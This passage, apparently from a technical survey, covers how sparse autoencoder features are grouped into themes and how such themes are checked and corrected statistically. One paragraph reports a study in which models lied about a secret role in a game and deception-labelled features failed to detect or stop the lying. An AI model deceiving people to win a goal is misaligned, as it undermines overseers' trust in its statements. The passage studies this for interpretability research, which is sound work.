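| Output effect | What the model writes when each is amplified | They push the model toward similar text |

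The last three methods work without labels, so they can test groups that someone has made from labels.

### Clustering and searching the labels

In label clustering, an embedding model turns each label into a vector $e_i$, and the similarity of two labels is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i \rVert\,\lVert e_j \rVert}$$

A clustering algorithm then puts nearby labels in the same group. In 2023, OpenAI embedded its labels for GPT-2 neurons, clustered them and had GPT-4 name each cluster. A blog post by Willison, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, quotes this procedure. None of these steps checks whether the neurons in a cluster behave alike, and most of the labels had scored poorly. Marcílio-Jr and Eler also grouped SmolLM2 features by label similarity, with groups such as "Punctuations" and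 "Markers".

A newer approach starts from a list of concepts and searches for matching labels. Yan, Liu and colleagues (*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, 2025) took 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals. For each concept, they retrieved the Gemma 2 2B features whose Neuronpedia labels had a similarity to the concept above 0.5. Their tool displays the number of features in each category at each layer. Yan, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the quality of the labels.

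When Yan and colleagues searched labels for "fox", they consistently got features about Fox News, which would then count toward animals. But when they compared the features' vectors instead of the labels, the nearest neighbor was a feature for "wolf". Perhaps the Fox News feature responds to "fox" in both senses and its label covers only one. The label search alone isn't enough to distinguish this from a plain mismatch.

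*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses label similarity to analyze collections of documents. Its toolkit runs each document through Llama 3.3 70B and records every feature's highest activation. Someone who wants to sort the documents by tone enters phrases about tone, and the toolkit keeps only the features whose labels are similar to those phrases. It then clusters the documents by which of these features fire.

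Clustering documents tests the selected features indirectly, because the documents should group by tone if the features track tone. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier post on the project, describes such a test with 960 news paragraphs written by a language model. The paragraphs varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. With features selected by label, the researchers could cluster the paragraphs by any of the four, while ordinary text embeddings mostly grouped them by topic.

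Both the method and ordinary embeddings failed on two real collections, one labeled for sentiment and one for emotion. The post suggests that the method failed partly because it counts every selected feature equally. For example, if a search for emotions returned twenty features for sadness and two for surprise, small differences in sadness could outweigh large ones in surprise.

### Sorting by a language model

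A language model can also read the labels and sort them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) applies this method to attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt influence one another and the next word. Researchers usually simplify these graphs by hand, merging features for similar concepts, which can take one or two hours per graph.

Patel and colleagues have GPT-5 mini label each feature from five activating examples and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most. GPT-5 mini then reads the labels of the 50 most influential features, names some groups and assigns features to them. It sorts the remaining features into groups 50 at a time, then drops irrelevant groups and merges duplicates. Small graphs cost about five cents each.

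Groups that suit one prompt may not suit another. If the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas may get their own group while features for other Southern states share one. The instructions also discourage groups for punctuation and common words, so the lack of such groups isn't evidence that those features are missing.

To validate the groups, Patel and colleagues compared them with groups that people had made for 15 graphs of Gemma 2 2B. A language model wrote a description of each group. In one test, a language model had to use the description, in a separate query, to pick the group's member from ten feature labels. In the other, it had to pick which five of ten texts activate a member.

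| Groups | Picking the label | Picking the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Made by GPT-5 mini from the top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

GPT-5 mini's groups did better than people's groups only when the test used labels. That test favors GPT-5 mini's groups because the model formed them from labels of the same kind, whereas people may have used other information about the graph. When the test used actual texts, GPT-5 mini's groups and people's groups did equally well, and both did far better than random groups.

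Another test checked whether the groups affect the model's answers. In 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the model has to identify a state or country before it can name the capital. GPT-5 mini found a group for this intermediate step in 97 cases. Suppressing the group made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely. This is good evidence for groups about states and countries, but Patel and colleagues found that the method's labels were too coarse to capture how the model does arithmetic.

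Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compared a language model's groups with groups made without labels. The language model, gpt-oss-120b, captioned 50 features from their activations and sorted them into five groups by caption. Cao and colleagues' own method represents each feature by the activations on which it fires most strongly, weighted by strength. The distance between two features is the lowest cost of moving one set of weights onto the other:

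$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\,C_{pq}$$

Here $C_{pq}$ is the distance between the $p$-th activation of feature $i$ and the $q$-th activation of feature $j$, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved between them. Two features are close if they fire when the model is in similar internal states, even if they never fire on the same token.

In the evaluation, another language model used three members of a group to describe it, then tried to tell three other members from three outsiders. The table gives the share of correct answers over 200 graphs.

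| Method | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving weights between activations | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Language model | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Angle between decoder directions | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Half of the candidates are members, so guessing should give about 0.5. No method reliably produced groups whose other members were easy to recognize, though forcing 50 features into exactly five groups may have made the task harder.

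In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), people made the final decisions. GPT-4o suggested categories for each feature from its top tokens and example contexts, two experts independently assigned one, and a third settled disagreements. The two experts agreed on 84.2% of features. Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance, was 0.79:

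$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

These figures imply a chance agreement of about 25%, so the experts agreed much more often than they would have by chance. However, both saw GPT-4o's suggestions, which probably made their answers more similar. Their agreement also doesn't show that the language model uses the features in a category in similar ways.

### The angle between decoder directions

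The decoder angle is the angle between the directions that two features add to the reconstruction. Its cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) clusters decoder directions because features in a cluster write into similar parts of the model's activation and may together encode one variable. Such groups can cut across ordinary categories. In Yan and colleagues' work, one neighborhood contains features for sugar, honey and bees, which a list of categories would split between food and animals.

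A small angle between two features' decoder directions doesn't mean that they fire on similar texts, because the encoder controls firing. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a feature can have the right decoder direction for a concept and still almost never fire, because TopK selects other features instead. Zhang and Wang argue that similarity between encoder rows is also a poor guide to whether two features are redundant, because the encoder acts as a gate that has to stay closed on typical activations.

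Cao and colleagues also found that features with similar decoder directions can have different labels. They matched features in neighboring layers by decoder angle and had a language model judge whether the labels in each pair were similar. It judged them similar for 66% of pairs in GPT-2 but only 20% in Gemma 2 2B. When features were matched by their activations instead, the figures were 68% and 59%. The two features in each pair came from separately trained SAEs, so decoder angles may agree with labels more often within a single SAE.

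Features for ordered or cyclic concepts are especially hard to group by the angle between their directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B arranges values such as ages, temperatures and days along curves. An SAE can cover a curve with many features that each respond to one stretch of it. In an idealized dictionary with one feature for each day of the week and directions evenly spaced around a circle, the cosine is 0.62 for neighboring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. A rule that links features with a cosine of at least 0.5 would link Monday to Tuesday but not to Thursday, although grouping by label would correctly put all three under weekdays.

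### Features that fire together

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) group features that fire on the same documents into "feature families", each with a general parent feature and several more specific children. They trained their SAEs on embeddings of about 420,000 astronomy and computer science abstracts, with one vector for each abstract.

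To find the families, they kept only features whose labels predicted firing well, and counted the abstracts $C_{ij}$ on which both feature $i$ and feature $j$ fire. They divided this by $f_i$, the number on which feature $i$ fires:

$$C^{\text{norm}}_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{f_i}$$

They discarded links below 0.1, then kept the strongest links that connect the features without forming a loop. Each remaining link points from the more common feature to the rarer one, so following the links down from a parent collects its family. They then removed the parents and repeated the process to find smaller families.

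Suppose a parent feature for galaxies fires on 1,000 abstracts and a child feature for spiral galaxies fires on 100, with 90 in common. The link is 0.9 as a share of the child's abstracts and 0.09 as a share of the parent's. If a second child, for dwarf galaxies, also fires on 100 abstracts but shares only two with the first, the link between the children is 0.02. The children belong together because they share a parent, but a rule that required every pair in a group to fire together often would separate them.

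O'Neill and colleagues tested the families by having GPT-4o write a description of each and use it to predict which abstracts would activate the family. The typical F1 score was between 0.73 and 0.86, depending on the dictionary. The test used only abstracts with strong activations, so it doesn't cover weak ones. Only 23% to 41% of features belonged to a family that passed a strict standard. The hierarchy was much clearer in some dictionaries than in others. In one astronomy dictionary, child features fired with their parent about 12 times as often as with one another, but in the largest computer science dictionary the ratio was only 1.2.

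Firing together can also result from the choice of texts. Jiang and colleagues looked for pairs of features that often fire in the same document but have dissimilar labels. They measured how much more often a pair occurs together than independent features would, using normalized pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of documents on which feature $i$ fires, and $p(i,j)$ is the share on which both features fire. The result is 1 if the features always occur together and 0 if they are independent. In a sample of the Pile, features for questions and answers occurred with features for software in discussions in the style of Stack Exchange, one of the Pile's sources. In a different corpus, these two kinds of feature might rarely occur together.

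Features for different values of one concept have the opposite problem. A token that activates "Monday" will rarely activate "Thursday", so these features seldom fire together even though they belong to one theme. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for pairs that fire together unusually often or unusually rarely. They record only whether each feature fires ($z_i = 1$) or not ($z_i = 0$), and fit an Ising model, a tool from physics for networks of on-off units:

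$$P(z) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,z_i z_j\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ reflects how readily feature $i$ fires, and $J_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ make each other more likely to fire and negative if they make each other less likely to fire. On artificial data with known curves, grouping the features by $J$ recovered the curves. On a real model, the method found both known curves and new ones. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that similar decoder directions are not enough to find such groups.

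### Effects on the output and the wedding example

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, group features by what happens when the model writes with a feature amplified. For every feature in a dictionary of 16,384 for Gemma 2 2B, they generated 896 short texts. They then ran these texts and ordinary ones through the SAE and compared the average activations:

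$$y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{amplified}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}[f(x)]$$

Each amplified feature has a vector $y$, with one entry for every feature in the dictionary. An entry is positive if amplifying the first feature leads to text that activates the entry's feature more. Two features are related in this sense if their vectors are similar.

A feature's effect on the model's output can differ from what makes it fire. One feature fires on the names of months, but only when they follow a day, as in "1st of January". A year often comes next, and amplifying the feature makes the model write the digits of years. The feature could therefore be grouped under months based on its activating examples, or under years based on its effect. *ADAG* (2026), which groups neurons in attribution graphs, handles such cases by describing each group twice, once for the texts that activate it and once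 for the output it promotes.

In an earlier experiment on the first version of Gemma 2B, Chalnev and colleagues started from a wedding feature and searched for related ones, first by moving between features with similar output effects and then by moving between features with similar decoder directions. In both searches, they added the features they thought belonged.

| Found only by decoder direction | Found only by output effect | Found by both |
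|---|---|---|
| Parents, siblings | Wedding invitation, bride and groom, ceremony, familial relationships, photography, venue, party, marriage act, romantic, in-laws, newly-wed | Wedding, marriage, wife, husband, relationship |

Comparing output effects turned up 16 features and comparing decoder directions turned up seven, with five in common. The features found by direction were mostly about family members, while those found by effect were also about the wedding itself. A search for labels similar to "wedding" would probably miss "photography" and "party", even though amplifying those features has similar effects to amplifying others in the group.

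The two methods differ because a feature's direction determines only its direct effect on next-token scores. Features with nearly the same direction raise the scores of nearly the same tokens. But later layers also process what a feature adds, so features with different directions can still lead to similar text.

The example covers one concept, and the researchers chose its members by hand without a blind check, so it can't show which method is better in general. Amplifying the month feature had its largest effect on a feature that fires on 45% of tokens and has no clear pattern. That effect was more than three times the next largest. If common features like this respond to many kinds of amplification, unrelated features could appear to have similar output effects.

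### Different labels for parts of one concept

Grouping features by label can separate features that each cover part of the same concept. Suppose one feature fires on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "stable", and another fires on "state". An explainer might label the first "words starting with 'sta'" and the second "states and governments". Grouping by label would then put the first under spelling and the second under politics.

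If the first feature also fires on "state", this division is harmless. But if absorption stops it from firing there, the "state" feature also has to carry the information about the word's spelling. The first label then covers a word on which its feature doesn't fire, and the second leaves out part of what its feature does. Someone has to compare the two to see how they are related, which is why Kim and colleagues had the experts using DECODE judge possible splits in pairs.

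How often absorption happens depends on the dictionary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measured it for features that detect a word's first letter. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features, of which 20 to 40 fire at a time, absorption affected 22–32% of the test words that a separate classifier had identified correctly. In TopK SAEs where at least 160 features fire at a time, it affected no more than 2.4%. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, also measures partial absorption and cases where several features share the missing part, because the original measure overlooked some of these.

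Poor labels can also hide a relation between features. According to the earlier post on Jiang and colleagues' toolkit, pairs of features that fire together but have dissimilar labels often have a bad label or respond to the same token. The post's own results include a possible example. When a language model rewrote chatbot answers in a more organized tone, three features became more common than any others. Two had labels about the places where questions begin or where answers follow them, in teaching material and other formal exchanges. The third was labeled "Qt framework and Q-prefixed technology terms".

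Qt is a toolkit for writing software, so a label search would put the third feature under programming. But it is unlikely that so many of the rewritten answers mention Qt. A simpler explanation is that all three features respond to the letter Q at the start of a question, although the post doesn't test this.

### Similar labels for features that fire on different texts

The opposite error occurs when a label is broader than its feature. Neuronpedia labels one Qwen3-4B feature as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". *SAGE* (2025), which has a language model test and revise its labels, reports tests showing that the feature detects only "can't". If another feature detected only "don't", an explainer could easily give it the same label, and the two would look like duplicates even though they fire on different words. The same may be true of the two Llama features whose labels both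 describe punctuation marks and their use.

Arithmetic is a clearer test because researchers can run every possible input. Cao and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B all 100 sums of two single-digit numbers and recorded which features fired at the equals sign. Each feature has its own pattern. One might fire whenever the first number is 5, and another for certain results. A label such as "addition problems" would fit all of them and hide these differences.

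They then chose 100 of these features at random and used several methods to find the most similar feature to each. Ten volunteers compared the suggestions without knowing which method had produced them, and ranked matches made from activations substantially higher than those made from decoder directions or by a language model. In this case, a theme called "addition" would be correct even though its members aren't interchangeable.

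Stock phrases may draw unrelated labels together as well. Explainers often begin labels with the same words, such as "references to" or "terms related to", and an embedding represents the whole label, including these words. As a simplified model, suppose that an embedding is the sum of a part for the phrase and a part for the subject:

$$e = a\,s + b\,t$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are perpendicular unit vectors for the phrase and the subject, and $a$ and $b$ are their weights. Suppose also that different phrases and different subjects are perpendicular to one another. The cosine is then

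$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2} \quad\text{for the same phrase and different subjects}$$

$$\frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2} \quad\text{for different phrases and the same subject}$$

If $a^2 = 3$ and $b^2 = 2$, the values are 0.6 and 0.4. The label "terms related to contract law" would then be closer to "terms related to kitchen equipment" than to a differently worded label about contract law.

This explanation is inferred from a simplified model rather than measured. Real embedding models don't add phrases and subjects so neatly, and training may teach them to give stock phrases little weight. But the "Markers" group, in which most labels mention double angle brackets, fits this explanation. The problem should be worst for vague labels, because they contain little besides the stock phrase.

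### Why a feature count doesn't measure a theme's importance

Even if a group has the right members, the number of features in it can be misleading. A larger dictionary can divide the same subject into more features, as with "San Francisco". Chanin and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that may split into "algebra" and "geometry". Training with another random seed can also change which features the autoencoder learns.

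Larger dictionaries also contain features for subjects that smaller ones miss. When O'Neill and colleagues matched features between dictionaries of different sizes, some features in the larger dictionaries were narrower versions of features in the smaller ones, while others had little in common with their closest match. A theme can therefore have more features in a larger dictionary because its old features have split, because the dictionary covers more of the subject, or both.

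Several features can also represent one structure. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) clustered the decoder directions of published SAEs and calculated how many dimensions account for at least 80% of the variation within each cluster. The median cluster had 2.18 features per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral 7B. Part of the excess over one feature per dimension comes from the 80% threshold, because even perpendicular directions would usually give a ratio between about 1.25 and 1.5. The rest suggests that counting features overstates the number of separate things in a cluster, more so for GPT-2 than for Mistral.

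This overcounting varies by subject. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs divide some parts of a curve more finely than necessary and cover other parts with redundant features. If an SAE had twelve features for ages under 20 and three for ages over 60, the difference might reflect the SAE more than how well the model represents old age.

A count also gives equal weight to features that fire constantly and features that almost never do. In an extreme case that Zhang and Wang describe, about 2.5% of an SAE's features accounted for nearly all of its activation. An invented example shows what this can do to a comparison of themes:

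| Theme | Features | Tokens on which each fires, per 10,000 | Average strength when firing | Total activation per 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 40 | 1 | 4 | 160 |
| Medicine | 10 | 20 | 8 | 1,600 |

Medicine has ten times the total activation of law, even though law has four times as many features. Total activation is also an imperfect measure of importance, because it changes with the amount of medical text in the sample, and a weakly active feature can sometimes affect the output more than a strongly active one.

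Splitting a concept into more features raises a theme's count but can lower its average, so averaging over a group doesn't remove the effect of splitting. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) scores a cluster of features on each prompt by the share of its features that fire, or by their mean activation. If a dictionary has one feature for San Francisco and it fires on a prompt about the city, the share is 100%. If a larger dictionary divides the concept among eleven features and only one fires on the same prompt, the share is 9%.

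Finally, the list of labels may be incomplete. The Llama 3.3 70B dictionary that Jiang and colleagues use has 65,536 features, but they found labels for only 61,521. They suggest that Goodfire, which trained the SAE, may have removed a significant portion of the harmful features. If so, a count of labels about violence or abuse would be too low, even if the labels were grouped carefully.

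## How to check a theme before reporting it

Most features in a dictionary fall outside any one theme, so wrongly including even a small percentage of them can give the theme more wrong features than right ones. Suppose, using invented rates, that 164 of 16,384 features (1%) belong to a theme about law, and that selecting features by label picks up 80% of those that belong and 2% of those that don't. The selection would contain about 131 features that belong and 324 that don't.

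| | Belong | Don't belong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 131 | 324 | 455 |
| Not selected | 33 | 15,896 | 15,929 |
| Total | 164 | 16,220 | 16,384 |

Only 29% of the selected features belong to the theme. The theme appears to make up 2.8% of the dictionary, almost three times its real share.

### Correcting the size of a theme

Doctors have the same problem when they screen for a rare disease with an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for such tests in 1978 and apply it to judgments by language models:

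$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Here sensitivity is the share of features in the theme that the selection includes (80%), and specificity is the share of features outside the theme that it leaves out (98%). This is the sensitivity of the selection, not the feature sensitivity described earlier. The illustration gives

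$$\frac{0.0278 + 0.98 - 1}{0.80 + 0.98 - 1} = \frac{0.0078}{0.78} = 0.01$$

which recovers the true 1%. The correction repairs only the count, and doesn't show which 131 of the 455 features belong.

Lee and colleagues show that imperfect judgments overstate rare categories and understate common ones. With the rates above, labels would overstate any theme whose true share is below about 9% and understate any larger one. Correcting for these errors may hardly matter for larger categories. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies the correction when estimating how many add-ons for AI agents have security flaws. Its classifier flagged 26.1%, and a check of 200 add-ons put the classifier's sensitivity at 82.5% and its specificity at 94.2%, which gives a corrected share of 26.5%. With the same error rates, a flaw in 1% of add-ons would have appeared to affect 6.6%.

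### When the correction fails

The correction needs good estimates of both rates, which a small audit can't provide for a rare theme. If specificity is estimated from 100 features outside the theme and the true error rate is 2%, the audit should find about two wrong inclusions, but finding one or three would be unsurprising. Finding one would give a corrected share of 2.3%, and finding three would give −0.3%. The result is negative whenever the observed share is below the false positive rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out.

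Lee and colleagues' variance formula shows how large an audit would have to be. Because every feature in the dictionary has a label, one can leave out the term for sampling error in the observed share:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{(1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the true share, $q_0$ is specificity, $q_1$ is sensitivity, $m_0$ is the number of audited features outside the theme, and $m_1$ is the number inside it. Estimating the 1% to within half a percentage point would require auditing about 5,000 features from outside the theme.

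A small denominator also makes the result unstable. If a selection included 30% of the features in a theme and 25% of the rest, the denominator would be 0.05, and a one-percentage-point error in the specificity would change the result by nearly 20 percentage points.

Comparisons between themes can be wrong even with large audits, because labels may be more accurate for one subject than for another. Suppose that 1.5% of features are truly about medicine and 1% about law. Selecting by label finds 80% of the true features for each theme, but wrongly includes 1% of non-medical features and 2% of non-legal ones. Correcting both measured shares with the error rates for law would give 1% for law and 0.2% for medicine, which reverses their order.

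*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this kind of reversal in real data when language models graded other models' answers to biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, the denominator was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident result with the wrong sign. Each theme in a comparison therefore needs its own audit.

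Finally, the correction can't help if the selection is empty. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that flagged no failures in a batch of conversations, although it was known to miss most failures. Without independent checks by people, a measured rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate. Likewise, a search that finds no labels about refusal doesn't show that the dictionary has no refusal features.

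### A checking procedure

The times and dollar amounts below are rough estimates for the illustrated theme, based on an assumed two minutes per audited feature and the price of $200 per million labels that Paulo and colleagues give.

| Step | Can detect | Can't detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the definition | Features that readers can't place consistently | Wrong labels | Two or three hours |
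| Audit a random sample | Wrong members, and labels that fit only strong examples | Most missed members, and texts on which a feature should fire but doesn't | 13 hours for 400 features |
| Relabel with another explainer and corpus | Members that depend on either choice | Errors common to all the labelings | $13 for four sets of labels, plus computing time |
| Test on new texts | Features tied to a word, a language or a punctuation mark | Whether the model uses the feature | A few dollars and a day's work |
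| Compare with shuffled labels and random groups | Results that almost any group would give | Whether the theme has the right name | Computing time |
| Report the settings | Nothing directly, but others can repeat the work | Wrong labels | Under an hour |

Researchers should define a theme before reading the labels, because it is easy to widen a theme to fit whatever turns up. A theme called "deception", for example, could cover texts about liars, false statements by the model itself, or both, and the definition should say which. It should also say how many of a feature's examples must fit, and at what activation strengths. Two people can then apply the definition separately to about 30 features. If they often disagree, the definition needs more work.

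Auditing a random sample of the selected features gives an estimate of how many belong to the theme. Readers should judge each feature from snippets at all activation strengths, without seeing its label or knowing whether it was selected. If they audit 100 of the 455 selected features and find that 29 belong, the whole selection probably contains between 95 and 170 true members. This is far more precise than correcting the share of features selected with a specificity estimated from 100 features, and takes about the same amount of work.

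Missed members are harder to find. Only 33 of the 15,929 excluded features belong to the theme, so a random sample of 300 would most likely contain one or none of them. Even if it contained none, there could still be almost 160 missed members. It also helps to search the excluded features that fire most on legal texts, or whose decoder directions are close to those of confirmed members. This search can add members to the theme, but because it isn't random, it can't be used to estimate how many are still missing.

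Labeling the features with every combination of two explainers and two corpora gives four sets of labels, which show whether a feature's place in the theme depends on the explainer, the corpus or both. The comparison should use the lists of members rather than the wording of the labels, because van der Ben and colleagues found that labels can stay similar while scores change a great deal.

They propose a "Stability Check" for scores. They count it as a warning if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top-scoring lists overlap by less than twice the chance level. This overlap threshold is too low for a theme. Two random selections of 455 features would share about 1.4% of their combined members, so two versions of a theme could pass with an overlap of 3%.

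Keeping only the features that two labelings both place in the theme can help a great deal. If both labelings had the error rates in the illustration and their errors were independent, they would agree on about 111 features, and 94% of those would belong. But explainers often make the same mistakes, especially when they receive the same snippets. If half of the 324 wrong features appeared in both selections, only 39% of the shared features would belong. Requiring agreement would also exclude about a third of the true members.

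A theme's features should be tested on two sets of new texts. The first set should keep the topic fixed while the wording, language and punctuation vary, as in Karne's translated sentences. The second should keep the punctuation and sentence structure but change the topic, as in the test for surface labels. If the first set is about law, a legal feature should keep firing across it and mostly stop in the second. A language model can write the texts, but people need to check that each version has the intended meaning.

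In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) show how a theme can fail on new texts. They put models in a game where lying about their secret role was the easiest way to win. In Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive in most examples of lying. Only one of the expected features, with a label about secrecy, fired reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning features with deception labels up or down did not stop the lying.

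DeLeeuw and colleagues call these findings preliminary. The labels may also have been accurate, if the features respond to text about deception rather than text in which a speaker lies. The mistake would then be in how the theme was defined, because a group of features that responds to text about deception does not detect lying.

One check is to compare the theme with random groups of the same size, made by shuffling the labels among all the features and repeating the selection. Someone can do this a thousand times and count how often a random group separates legal texts from others as well as the real group does. The random groups should contain features that fire about as often as those in the theme, because features that fire constantly behave differently from ones that rarely fire.

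A theme can pass a comparison with random groups of features even when most of its members don't belong. In the illustration, 131 of the 455 selected features are legal, while a random group of that size would contain about five. The selection would easily pass, although 71% of its members are not legal features. A harder test compares the theme with features from a neighboring subject, such as government or business.

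*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) reports a similar limitation of a different shuffle test. Assigning activation strengths to the wrong features made reconstruction much worse in three language models, but the paper notes that this could also happen with a dictionary that has no interpretable features.

Controls matter even more when searching the whole dictionary for features that distinguish two sets of texts. At the usual 5% significance level, about 819 of 16,384 features would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon, because it hadn't corrected for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the problem with a randomly initialized BERT, whose activations appeared to correlate with the sentiment of film reviews. It recommends both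 correcting for multiple tests and repeating the analysis on a randomly initialized network.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used a shuffle test that accounts for the number of features searched. They randomly reassigned texts to groups 200 times and each time recorded the largest difference that any feature showed. To count as real, a difference has to be large compared with these maximums.

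Their work also shows why a claim about a theme's effect on the model's output needs its own test. One feature in a small Qwen model had a label about reminders that the speaker is an AI. Such reminders appeared in 87.5% of the model's normal answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature to a moderate setting replaced them with a contemplative, philosophical voice, though only a minority of the answers at that setting were fully coherent.

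Changing a model's activations in any direction can also damage its writing, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared features with random directions that changed the activations by the same amount. Suppressing three features together produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions. The damage therefore depended on which directions they changed, not only on how much they changed them.

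Van der Ben and colleagues' reporting checklist covers the corpus, the sampling method for examples, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. A report on a theme should also state the model, the layer, the SAE, the explainer's prompt and the date of the labels. It should include the theme's definition, the audit results and the feature numbers of its members, so that others can test the same group even after the labels change.

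### Using labels to find something to test

Some projects avoid much of this work because their conclusions don't depend on the labels. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) argues that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, meaning cases where the researcher can't name the relevant concept in advance, even if it turns out to be a familiar one, such as surprise.

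One explanation for the mixed results of SAEs is that a list of thousands of candidate concepts is more useful when nobody knows which one to look for. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. In another, prompting and fine-tuning were better than SAEs at making a model write about a chosen concept. In both cases, the researchers had named the concept beforehand.

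Once a label suggests a concept, researchers can check every text for that concept directly, without using the feature's activations. This check will show whether the suggested pattern is real, even if the feature misses half the relevant texts or the label describes it badly. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that others may consider known concepts the more important problem, and that SAEs may still prove useful there.

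Their main example is HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. It looks for properties of texts that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines gets more clicks. The method works as follows:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the texts, with one vector per text.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty that leaves only 20 of them in use.
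3. Have GPT-4o write three candidate labels for each of these features from texts with high and low activations. Keep the label that best separates 100 texts of each kind.
4. Have GPT-4o-mini check new texts for the concept in each label, and test whether the concepts predict the outcome there.

The last step doesn't use the SAE. Movva and colleagues applied the method to headlines, restaurant reviews and US congressional speeches. They tested 20 labels for each collection, or 60 hypotheses in total. A hypothesis counted as significant if it helped predict the outcome in a regression with the other 19 from its collection, after a correction for the number of tests.

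They compared the method with three others. BERTopic groups texts by topic, NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and labels its units, and HypoGeniC uses a language model to generate hypotheses from examples. The times and costs are for the speeches.

| Method | Significant hypotheses out of 60 | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 24 | 15 hours | $69.92 |
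| BERTopic | 23 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | 10 hours | $11.02 |

For headlines, one successful hypothesis was that mentioning surprise or shock attracts clicks, and another was that asking the reader a direct question reduces them. The 15 hypotheses that failed show why the final test is useful, since each had a plausible label and came from a feature that predicted the outcome in the training data.

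Movva and colleagues also prove how far a bad label can weaken a good feature. Let $Z$ be 1 if the feature fires on a text and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 if the text contains the concept in the label. For an outcome $Y$ between 0 and 1, they measure predictive strength as

$$S(Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|$$

and show that

$$S(\hat{Z}) \ge S(Z) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\, \Pr[Z=0])}$$

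Of the texts that contain the concept, precision is the share that activate the feature. Of the texts that activate the feature, recall is the share that contain the concept. Suppose both are 0.9, and the feature and the concept each occur in 10% of texts. The label's strength can then be at most 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, below the feature's, so if the feature's strength is 0.30, the label's is at least 0.19. The significant headline hypotheses had strengths of only 0.09 to 0.26. The bound guarantees little for effects this small, so the evidence has to come from the test on new texts.

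That test could repeat an error in the labels, because GPT-4o-mini both helped choose them and checked the new texts. A statistically significant hypothesis also may not describe a cause. In the speeches, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicted a Republican speaker, but this may only reflect the majority party's role in running the Senate. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the method to account for other variables the researcher names when selecting features, which could help in such cases.

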